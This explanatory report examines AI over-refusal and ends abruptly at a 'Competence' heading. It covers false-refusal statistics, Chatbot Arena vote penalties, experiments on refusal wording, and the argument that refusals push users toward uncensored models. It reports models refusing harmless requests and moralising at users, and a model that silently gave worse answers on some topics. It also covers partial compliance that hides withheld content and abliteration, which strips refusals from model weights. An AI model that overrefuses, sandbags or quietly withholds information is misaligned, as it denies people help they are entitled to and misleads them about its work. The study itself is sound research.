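# How over-refusal affects users' satisfaction, trust and turn to uncensored AI models

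## What over-refusal is and how it is said to drive users away

Over-refusal is the tendency of an AI assistant to refuse requests it could have answered without harm. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to reply to users. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a bomb, and many also add separate filters. Both methods are imperfect, so assistants sometimes refuse ordinary questions.

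A common argument is that over-refusal makes people less safe, as well as irritating them, because users who are refused too often leave the careful assistant for a model that refuses nothing. This may be true, but it depends on several claims, about users' tastes, opinions and behaviour and about the resulting harm, and evidence for one gives little support to the next.

### What counts as a refusal

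A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to do what the user asked. For example, someone asks for a mocking poem about a neighbour, and the assistant answers that it would rather not write one. Models sometimes say they won't do a task and then do it anyway, or say they will and then don't. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore judged each reply by what it delivered in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how 16 models refuse.

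Models refuse requests for different reasons. In a safety refusal, the model declines because of harm, law or propriety, as when a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret. In a technical refusal, it lacks the information or ability to help, as when a commuter asks whether the 8.15 is running late and the assistant has no live timetable. Researchers differ on which kinds they count, so two published "refusal rates" may not measure the same thing. Li and colleagues count both kinds, and divide safety refusals by whether the model points to its own rules or calls the request wrong. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, count only safety refusals.

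Over-refusal consists of false refusals, which are refusals of requests that are harmless or that the model's own policy allows. Eric Hartford's 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models* reprints an example from the training data of WizardLM, an early open chat model. The user sets a word puzzle that involves pretending to be a spy and hiding "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The recorded answer is a refusal to assist in "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage".

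Partial compliance falls between answering and refusing. The model gives general or safe information and leaves out the risky part. For example, if a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and how much, an assistant might name the combinations to avoid but leave out the quantities. Definitions of partial compliance also vary. Li and colleagues count a reply as partial compliance only if it delivers a recognisable piece of what the user asked for. If it gives useful safety advice but none of the requested content, they count it as a refusal with an alternative attached.

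### Where the models run

ChatGPT and Claude are hosted assistants. Users reach them through the provider's website, app or programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The provider keeps the model on its own machines, where it can watch for abuse and change the filters quickly. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run or alter the model on their own computer.

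Open-weight models can still refuse often. Most of the open chat models that Hartford listed in 2023 refused much as ChatGPT did, because their makers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses. One such alteration, called abliteration, edits the model's weights (its parameters) to suppress its tendency to refuse. Once a copy is on a user's own computer, no provider can add a filter or take it back, which is most of what people mean when they call these models less safe.

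### How often assistants refuse harmless requests now

In tests, AI models rarely refuse requests they should answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports test results for five of the company's models. The testers sent each model single requests that it should answer, on sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how often it declined. They also sent harmful requests covering the same areas and languages, and counted the replies that gave no help with the harm.

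| Model | False refusals, API | False refusals, claude.ai | Safe replies to harmful requests, API | Safe replies to harmful requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered | 97.09% | not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% | 98.79% |

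On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, Opus 5 would refuse about one in 200 such questions. Anthropic adds a system prompt there, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. False refusals and safe replies are both more common with the system prompt than without it, though the two set-ups also differ in how often the model reasons before it answers, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Sonnet 5 has both the safest replies and the most false refusals on claude.ai. Without the system prompt, it still has the most false refusals but ranks fourth of five for safety on harmful requests, so more false refusals do not always come with safer replies.

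These are one company's scores for its own models on its own questions, and they don't cover ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. They are also averages across subjects, which can hide differences between subjects. Anthropic reported in Sonnet 5's system card that, on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refused more harmless ones.

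Outside audits also exist, but their results go out of date faster. In the summer of 2025 Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics. The refusal rate ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model. Few people ask an assistant to recite an encyclopedia, but the text is so neutral that nearly every refusal looks like a false one, at least by the standards of a reader outside China. The rates also changed without any announcement. GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse passages on medication abortion in early September. A system card describes a model at its release, so users may see different behaviour a few months later.

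### Why users meet something other than the test rate

Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the live safeguards that its models have in use, and for Fable 5 those safeguards matter more than the model's own tendency to refuse. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic described the model's over-refusal as very low. In the launch post the same month, it warned that the classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, would sometimes catch harmless requests. These statements can both be true because the first is about the model and the second is about the classifiers.

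Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.49% in the table, because a session may contain dozens of requests, while the 0.49% is based on single questions that the testers chose for their sensitivity. The 5% figure also includes sessions in which the classifiers were right to intervene.

It is easier to guess how often they were wrong in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post from August, says that the company launched the model with a block on almost all biology queries and expected many false positives. The update cut biology interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, and was meant to let through questions such as how to read one's lab results or what a symptom means. The post also says that some false refusals are deliberate. The classifiers have a safety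 margin, which means they block some requests that Anthropic thinks are very likely benign, because a missed weapons request could be catastrophic. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed fully blocked. If a vaccine researcher asks a harmless question in one of those fields, the policy is working as intended when the model refuses, but the refusal is still false by the definition above. A developer that scores its models against its own policy might not count it.

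The filters have since loosened. Anthropic's launch page from November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), presents the two as a single model with stricter safeguards on Fable. Vetted organisations can apply for the Mythos version. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, a figure that also comes from Anthropic.

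What users see after a block depends on whether they use Anthropic's apps or the API. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that in the apps, a weaker model answered in Fable 5's place, while through the API the same flag produced an outright refusal unless the developer had switched on a fallback. Users may not even notice a restriction. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release over a passage in its system card, which revealed that the model would give worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Studies of how users react to refusals mostly concern outright, visible ones.

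### Where the claim comes from

Hartford is often a starting point for the argument. He had just released four uncensored models and was writing, he explained, because many people had asked how he did it. He made four arguments for such models. First, American popular culture is one culture among many, and each group deserves its own model. Second, refusals block legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, erotic role-play or satisfying curiosity about how a bomb works. Third, a program on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster does. Fourth, anyone who wants to build different values into a model needs one without values already built in.

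His complaint in the post was about refusals in open models that people run on their own machines. He thought refusals were a good thing in public chatbots, and he does not claim that they drive users away from ChatGPT. The post does describe a motive for seeking a less cautious model, which is that cautious ones block valid uses, and it offers a product to people who have that motive. Someone else went further and concluded that "caution makes the world less safe".

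Researchers began studying the refusals themselves at about the same time. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer, many of which use alarming words in innocent senses. They named the problem "exaggerated safety". XSTest includes no users, so it can show that models refuse safe prompts but not how people react. Users' reactions remain largely conjecture in later work too. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing may affect whether users come to distrust it or just rephrase, but they did not test this. Dai and colleagues note that over-moderation of AI systems has been studied much less than under-moderation.

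### The claim, link by link

Spelled out, the argument has five links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. A refusal displeases the user. To show this, researchers need ratings or votes on two replies to the same request, one that answers and one that declines, so that the topic itself does not do the work.
2. The user thinks less of the model. This takes measures of trust or perceived ability that reach beyond the refused request. Annoyance at one reply can pass.
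3. The user stops, retries or leaves. Conversation logs are better than stated intentions here, and they need a comparison group, because people drop chats all the time for no reason. A retry that works ends the story.
4. Some who leave choose an uncensored model. Somebody has to follow people from one system to another, or at least ask adopters what they used before and why they switched. Download counts cannot settle it, since privacy, price and curiosity bring people to the same models.
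5. The uncensored model does more harm. The comparison is with what the same people would have done, or suffered, had they stayed.

Roughly, the links multiply:

$$\text{extra harm} = N \times (p_r - p_a) \times u \times (h_u - h_a)$$

Here N is the number of users who meet a false refusal, p_r is the share who leave after one, and p_a is the share who would have left even after a proper answer. Of the extra users who leave because of the refusal, u is the share who take up an uncensored model. The average harm per person is h_u with that model and h_a with the assistant. As an invented example, if a million people meet a false refusal, 2% leave because of it and 5% of those take up an uncensored model, the result is 1,000 people. Whether that is a lot depends entirely on the difference between h_u and h_a.

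The last bracket is also a problem for the claim. Someone who met a *false* refusal had, by definition, asked for something harmless, and a harmless request does no more damage on an uncensored model. For harm to rise, that person must later ask for something worse, be harmed in a conversation where a careful assistant would have stepped in (about suicide, say), or help sustain a supply of models that more dangerous people use. All of these are possible, but displeasure at refusals is not evidence for any of them. The sum also leaves out the harm that caution prevents, since a filter that mistakenly blocks lab results may also block weapons research, as intended.

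Much of the available research measures refusals of every kind, and some of it measures only refusals of harmful requests. Li and colleagues, for example, used 200 prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. Records of real votes and chats include refusals of both harmful and harmless-looking requests. General studies may therefore understate how much a false refusal annoys users, since a person with an innocent question has more reason to feel insulted. But they may well overstate the effect of false refusals on whether users leave and where they go. A person with an innocent question can usually get an answer by rewording it or asking a competitor, while someone who wants what every hosted assistant forbids can turn only to an uncensored model.

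## How users vote when one of two models refuses

The best-known evidence that refusals displease users comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one reply or declares a tie. The site first used these votes to rank models by Elo score, the rating system used in chess, and later switched to a related method that gives better estimates, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025).

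According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the person who votes is the one who wrote the prompt, except in the site's video contests. The voter therefore knows what they wanted. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founding paper, reports that over 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. The site's creators, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, have called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Votes are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for satisfaction.

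### Sorting the replies

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how much less often users vote for a model when it refuses. Of the 57,477 comparisons in the data, Pasch kept the 49,938 in which the user sent only one prompt. In a longer chat, the vote might depend on later messages, including attempts to get a model to answer after it refused.

That left nearly 100,000 replies, too many to read, so Pasch searched for phrases that often signal a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and found about 6,700 comparisons. He labelled both replies by hand in 1,750 of them, sorting the 3,500 replies into five classes. Two classes are refusals, one for safety reasons, which Pasch calls "ethical", and one for technical reasons. Two more are disclaimers, in which the model mentions a concern or a limitation but still attempts the task. For example,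 one model wrote that it did not encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formula. A disclaimer differs from partial compliance because the full answer may follow it. The fifth class, normal replies, covers everything else.

Pasch then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to assign the labels. On labelled replies held out of training, it matched the hand label 88% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five classes. However, one person assigned all the hand labels. When GPT-4-turbo labelled the same replies, its agreement with the hand labels was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Pasch reviewed 50 of the disagreements and sided with the hand label in 49, though he was checking his own work. The classifier's mistakes probably make real differences between classes look smaller more than they create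 false ones.

### The refusal penalty

| Type of reply | Number of replies | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 1.09 |
| Disclaimer, safety | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 1.12 |
| Disclaimer, technical | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 0.77 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 0.35 |
| Safety refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.16 |

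The last column is the win rate divided by the loss rate. For safety refusals that is 0.08 / 0.51, or about 0.16, so they lost roughly six times for every win. Normal replies won slightly more often than they lost.

These averages include comparisons in which both models refused, leaving the user little to choose between. Against a normal reply, safety refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13%, and safety disclaimers 27%. The 4% figure is the most informative result in the study because both models received the same prompt, so a sensitive topic cannot by itself explain it.

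Pasch also ran a regression, a method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. In simplified form:

$$\text{win} = a + b_s S + b_t T + c_1 \cdot \text{length} + c_2 \cdot \text{similarity} + \text{other controls}$$

Here win is 1 if the reply won and 0 if it lost or tied. S is 1 for a safety refusal, T is 1 for a technical refusal, and both are 0 for a normal reply. Similarity measures how close the reply's meaning is to the prompt's. The other controls include disclaimers, the model that wrote the reply and the type of reply it competed against. The estimate for b_s is −0.375, so a safety refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, other things being equal. A technical refusal lowers it by about 21 points.

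The fall of 37 points can be larger than the 36% win rate because the 36% is an average over all opponents. Refusals often meet other refusals, which a normal reply would usually beat. The models that refuse may also be better liked when they do answer. In a companion paper that left out the adjustment for which model wrote the reply, Pasch found a penalty of 32 points.

### What softens the penalty

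Longer safety refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with a win rate 1.6 points higher. A bare "I can't help with that" is short and would fit any request, so it scores low on both measures. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference.

Pasch concludes that models should explain their refusals and offer alternatives. That may be good advice, but length is a crude measure of whether a refusal does either. A long refusal might win because it explains the decision, because it includes something useful, or because the classifier mistook a partial answer for a refusal. Experiments that change only the wording are better suited to separating these explanations.

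Pasch also ran every prompt that had drawn a safety refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. Refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% on the 796 flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the 1,859 unflagged ones. Pasch interprets this as users accepting a refusal more readily when the request is plainly inappropriate. But the other model may also have refused flagged prompts more often, which would produce more ties and fewer losses even if voters were no more tolerant. The results for individual categories are less reliable. Pasch's table gives identical rates for sexual and violent prompts, although the groups differ greatly in size, so at least one row may be a copying error.

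Some of the 1,859 unflagged prompts, 70% of the total, probably drew false refusals, since Pasch mentions light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. But *EvalTree* (2025) cautions that the tool may fail to flag many toxic prompts, so a model may have been right to decline others. The tool could also wrongly flag a harmless prompt, such as a novelist's request for a murder scene. Pasch did not compare each prompt with the refusing model's own policy, so the 7% is only a rough estimate of how voters treat false refusals. Even so, the win rate on flagged prompts was only 11%, which suggests that most of the penalty does not depend on the refusal being a mistake.

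### AI judges are more lenient

Developers often use an AI model in place of human voters because it is cheap and fast. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* notes that these AI judges help rank models, score benchmarks and train new models. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to two such judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The penalties in the table are percentage-point falls in win rate, estimated by a regression with fewer controls than the one above.

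| Who judged | Safety refusals: wins | Losses | Ties | Safety-refusal penalty | Technical-refusal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 12 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 23 | 29 |

GPT-4o picked the safety refusal almost four times as often as people did, but the refusal lost at almost the same rate with both. Much of the gap in wins arose because people often declared a tie where GPT-4o chose a winner.

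Ties cannot fully explain the difference between human and AI votes. People also declared many ties on technical refusals (39%), yet the win rate for these refusals was only 27% with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 16% among people. Both AI judges seem to be lenient towards safety refusals in particular. Pasch suspects that models trained to behave safely also favour safe-looking behaviour in other models, but he could not test this without access to their training.

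A developer who relies on such a judge could release a model that refuses more than users like and see only a small drop in its score. If the judge's verdicts are also used in training, the next model may learn to refuse more. Pasch warns of this loop but doesn't claim that users are right and the judges wrong. When someone asks for help hurting another person, the judge's lenient score for a refusal may well be better than a user's vote against it.

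Developers can also partly fix the problem by telling a judge what to reward. Pasch gave the judges a general instruction to pick the better answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses GPT-5-mini during training specifically to discourage refusals of harmless prompts, and the worst grade covers replies that moralise or scold. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses rubrics that count refusal as correct when a request is dangerous. Pasch's two judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently even without special instructions.

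### Newer votes and other voters

Later Arena data show the same dislike of refusals. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed two larger releases of votes, on models as recent as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, leaving out questions with a single correct answer, such as maths problems. They used a program to find how paired replies tend to differ, rather than choosing the differences in advance, and a language model to describe each difference. They then estimated how each one related to the votes for replies of equal length. Refusing had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points.

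The 31 points and Pasch's 37 measure different things. Movva and colleagues set aside ties and compared the reply that refused more with the one that refused less, so their 31-point gap means the more refusing reply won roughly 35% of decided votes. In Pasch's data, safety refusals won about 14% of decided votes (8 out of 59). Voters may have become more forgiving, but the newer measure also counts more than outright refusals. It found refusal-like differences in 16% of the data, while a separate check found an outright refusal in only 8.8%.

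The newer study also mostly covers correct refusals. In the comparisons where the difference was clearest, one model had properly declined a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply. They also preferred replies with sexual descriptions or role-play by 14 points, even after the researchers removed every comparison containing an explicit refusal. Some of the apparent dislike of refusals may therefore be a preference for what the other model wrote. *EvalTree* also found that when one reply was toxic and the other was not, often because it was a refusal, Arena voters chose the toxic reply 51% of the time and the non-toxic one 28%, with the rest ties.

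These votes can change a model's ranking. Movva and colleagues reversed the results of the 1,000 comparisons in which the pattern was strongest, so that the refusal won. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point lead corresponds to winning about two-thirds of decided contests. The scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Developers who want their models to rank higher therefore have a reason to make them refuse less, even when refusing is right.

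Raters showed different preferences in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements that Anthropic researchers collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Replies that complied with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse than refusals. These raters also disliked evasive answers to questions in general. The two preferences might cancel out, which would explain why *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found little difference in refusals between the replies these raters chose and those they rejected.

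In PRISM, where participants discussed contested subjects such as abortion and religion, people marked a model down by 14 points for declining to give an opinion and by 8 points for being too definite. They seem to have wanted a balanced answer, which a refusal does not provide. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that Arena votes favour politeness and ethical remarks less than votes in other datasets do. The size of the refusal penalty therefore depends partly on who is voting and what they are trying to do.

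### From votes to dissatisfaction

Arena's voters chose to visit a site for testing AI models, and some probably came to see what the models would refuse. Pasch acknowledges that these voters may not represent ordinary users. Vote rigging is a less serious worry, because someone who rigs votes wants to promote a particular model and has no obvious reason to vote against refusals in general. The site also limits votes from each internet address and screens for bots, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites research suggesting that people can still inflate a ranking.

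The side-by-side layout matters more, because an Arena voter often sees the refusal next to a full answer, which proves that another model was willing to help. Someone using a single assistant sees only the refusal and may just rephrase the request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of ordinary chats for signs that refusals provoke complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies, and their share was about the same whether the user's feedback was positive or negative. This suggests that a refusal shown alone rarely draws an explicit complaint. But the most annoyed users may have left without complaining, and some of the positive feedback came from people encouraging a model to do something harmful.

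The refusals in Pasch's study also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, since he posted the first version in January 2025. Assistants now rarely refuse harmless requests in tests, but when they do refuse a sensitive one, the tone that Pasch thinks annoys people persists. Li and colleagues found in August 2026 that most of the models they tested still gave ethical reasons for refusing, which puts the blame on the user. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that companies moderate their chat websites more strictly than their APIs. Arena generally reaches hosted models through APIs, so people who use the companies' own apps may also meet refusals that Arena voters never saw.

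Voting takes one click and the voter gives up nothing, while leaving an assistant can mean abandoning saved chats, a subscription and a familiar tool that answers nearly everything else. Pasch's 37 points therefore do not measure the share of users who leave after a refusal. The votes do not show whether anyone who disliked a refusal then switched to another assistant. Researchers have built a market model on Arena data, but inferring a change of provider from a preferred reply requires further assumptions.

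## How the wording of a refusal changes users' reactions

Longer refusals did better in Arena votes, but it is unclear from the votes whether users liked the explanation, the extra help or something else. Experiments can separate these by showing people differently worded replies to the same request. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two such studies, one on requests the model was unable to fulfil and one on requests its maker's policy ruled out. The studies compared a brief baseline refusal that gave no reason with factual, diverting and opinionated refusals. Participants found the baseline the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else. Dai and colleagues, summarising several user studies, also report that people tend to prefer refusals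 that give explanations and offer alternatives over bare ones.

All four of these styles refuse the request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) added partial compliance and a full answer to the comparison, and also varied the user's reason for asking.

### One question, five replies

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight replies. The study used 20 neutral-sounding questions, each paired with a harmless and a harmful purpose. For example, one question was how to recover deleted messages from a phone, with the participant either helping a relative get back family photos and messages or wanting to expose someone else's private conversations.

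GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question without seeing the purpose. The examples below are invented to fit the study's definitions.

| Type of reply | What it might say about deleted messages |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because recovering messages could expose someone's private conversations." |
| Redirection | "I can't help you recover messages, but I can explain how to back up a phone so that you don't lose any in future." |
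| Partial compliance | "Deleted messages sometimes survive in a backup or in the phone's storage. The chances depend on the device and on how long ago it happened." |
| Full compliance | Step-by-step instructions for restoring a backup, and what to try without one |

Each participant saw four full answers and one of each of the other types. In one group, the chatbot answered fully when the purpose was harmless and held back when it was harmful. In the other group it did the reverse, so these participants received false refusals.

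Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7. The paper's regression implies these averages:

| Type of reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration | Would keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
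| Redirection | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised transparency ratings by about 1.5 points but satisfaction by only 0.8. People seem to find an explained refusal fairer without being much happier with it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants were less satisfied with refusals, even explained ones, than with answers the model had made up. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, partial compliance improved ratings more than an explanation did. Compared with a direct refusal, it scored two points higher on satisfaction and lowered the chatbot's ratings less than half as much on every measure.

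The last column records a stated intention after one reply to a pretend request, so it doesn't show whether users actually leave. In real conversations, users can continue by arguing or rephrasing. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) therefore treats refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop over a conversation.

### Whether it matters why the person asked

Zheng and colleagues report that the type of reply affected participants' ratings far more than the user's purpose did. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness (measured by η², or eta squared), and the user's purpose accounted for 0.04%. For ratings of how far the chatbot had complied, the figures were 52% and 0.08%, but this comparison is mainly a check that participants recognised the refusals as refusals.

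The paper concludes that developers should work on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting bad intent. However, the tiny figure for purpose understates its effect on reactions to refusals, because it averages over full answers and refusals. A harmful purpose made full answers seem slightly less appropriate and direct refusals more appropriate, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Adding up the paper's more detailed regression coefficients shows that a direct refusal scored about one point higher for appropriateness and about 0.7 points higher for satisfaction when the purpose was harmful than when it was harmless. With partial compliance, the purpose made almost no difference to satisfaction.

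Added together, the effects in the paper's regression suggest that an open refusal annoys people more when their purpose is harmless. The paper concludes the opposite because it interprets the coefficients for particular combinations of reply and purpose separately from the rest. But the regression also includes a term for whether the chatbot's behaviour suited the purpose, which in this design depends entirely on the purpose and on whether the chatbot answered fully. The regression therefore cannot separate these effects, and only their sums are meaningful.

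Participants were also role-playing, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in role. Someone told to imagine planning a fraud may have rated the reply from their own point of view, which would make a user's purpose seem less important than it is. A real user with an innocent reason for asking might be more offended by a refusal than a participant assigned that reason.

### What a refusal implies about the person who asked

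Pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally say, offers one explanation for that offence. Li and colleagues use its concept of face, the self-image a person claims in dealing with others. A refusal threatens face by rejecting what the person hoped for, which can make them feel less valued, and by limiting what they can do. People usually soften refusals with apologies, hedges or excuses.

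The reason given for a refusal also affects who gets blamed. A model asked to help read messages on someone else's phone might reply that it has no access to the phone, which puts the limitation on itself. It might cite its guidelines, which blames a rule. Or it might reply that reading other people's messages is wrong, which suggests that the user intends to spy and would feel like an accusation to someone helping a relative.

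In Li and colleagues' tests, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's rules, 1% claimed inability and 23% gave no reason. None of the models hedged their refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate for newer models had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

Bringing back apologies might not help much. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots moralise in their refusals even when they begin by apologising. Sympathetic wording can also imply an accusation. When a prompt asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional to anyone with thoughts of harming others. A novelist who asked the same question would get a reply implying that they might be violent.

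Li and colleagues are most concerned about requests related to suicide and self-harm. Models refused these requests more gently than those on other subjects, but about 40% of the refusals still described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. People who are suicidal or self-harming may already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards them.

These findings cover what models write, and all the prompts were harmful, so some of the disapproval was deserved. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, explained refusals scored higher than direct ones on every measure, which suggests that giving a reason is still better than giving none. But the experiment did not compare blaming the user with citing a rule, and its participants had little reason to take an accusation personally.

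### Why partial compliance does best

Partial compliance avoids much of the threat to face because the model never says no. Zheng and colleagues note that people use similar tactics to be polite when a plain refusal would strain a relationship. The user also gets a partial answer. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, they scored partial compliance 1.3 points below a full answer and a direct refusal 4.2 points below.

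The choice of questions may also have raised the ratings for partial compliance. Some were about how vaccines work or the benefits of a balanced diet, and people asking these may mostly want a general answer. General remarks are less useful to someone who needs specific steps to recover deleted messages. Across all the questions, partial compliance scored only 4.0 for helpfulness, the middle of the scale. Participants also had no real phone problem to solve, so a less negative rating does not show that a user's need was met.

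Full answers still scored 1.4 points higher on satisfaction, and participants preferred them even when playing someone with a harmful purpose. Zheng and colleagues call this concerning, but it is weak evidence that people want harmful content, because the researchers had screened every reply to exclude it. The full answer was the most useful reply to a mild question. A request for a working bomb design has no harmless full answer, so the study doesn't show how users would rate partial compliance with such a request.

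Partial compliance has a larger problem as a remedy, because it can mislead users. The study defines it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and users get no notice that anything is missing. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, presumably because they could not see what had been left out. Redirection, which openly declines and then offers related information, scored 1.3 points lower on satisfaction than partial compliance. Some of the advantage of partial compliance may therefore come from hiding the refusal.

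Users may be less forgiving if they find out that a model held information back without telling them, as the backlash over Fable 5's undisclosed weaker answers suggests. They may also act on incomplete information, or give up on a question that another assistant would have answered in full. A model could avoid these problems by giving the general information and saying plainly what it has left out, but the experiment did not test such a reply.

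### Why models rarely do it

Zheng and colleagues also tested how models respond when not told which strategy to use. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their own neutral-sounding questions and 440 questions from CASE-Bench, a test set of requests that sound harmful but can be harmless in context. Partial compliance was less common than the other refusal strategies, and it was rarest when the stated purpose was harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4 models relied most on direct refusals, while Claude tended to redirect.

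Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but partial compliance remains uncommon in newer ones. Li and colleagues, who define it more strictly, found it in 4% of replies to their harmful prompts. In 39% of refusals, the model provided some other useful information or content. That is closer to redirection, which participants responded to much less favorably than partial compliance.

Models rarely comply partially, and Zheng and colleagues think training partly explains why. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores replies, to teach an assistant which kinds of reply to produce. Zheng and colleagues gave the five types of reply to five publicly available reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four ways of holding back, and direct refusal scored highest with several of the scorers when the purpose was harmful.

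This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether training a model with different rewards would change its behaviour, and the companies behind the nine models may have used other reward models. The reward models tested also ranked replies differently, and two of them ranked full compliance first on harmful-sounding requests, whatever the purpose. Low scores for vague replies may also be justified, because harmless requests should get full answers. A reward model that gave vague replies high scores could train an assistant to withhold information from people entitled to it.

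## What users conclude about a model that refuses

People can dislike a reply without thinking less of whoever gave it. A teenager may be annoyed when a shop assistant won't sell him a knife, but he probably doesn't conclude that the shop is badly run. Similarly, a user who gives a refusal a low rating may or may not think less of the AI model, depending on what they take the refusal to mean.

Suppose a user asks for a limerick mocking a president, and the model replies only that it can't help. The user might decide that the model is incompetent and can't write limericks, or that it is biased and would have mocked a president from the other party. Or they might decide that it doesn't respect them, because it treats an adult who wants a joke as someone who needs supervision.

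These conclusions could lead users to look for different kinds of models. A user who thinks a model is incompetent will want a more capable one, which may refuse just as often. A user who thinks it is biased may want a model with different politics. A user who resents being supervised has the most direct reason to want a model that never refuses.

Researchers have most directly studied whether users think a model that refuses is competent, though they have not separated this from trust and liking. Studies of bias mostly record which requests models refuse, and the main work on respect analyses the wording of refusals, so neither shows whether users think the model is biased or disrespectful. Wester et al. and Zheng et al. asked people for their reactions, but mostly to particular replies rather than to the model as a whole.

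### Competence

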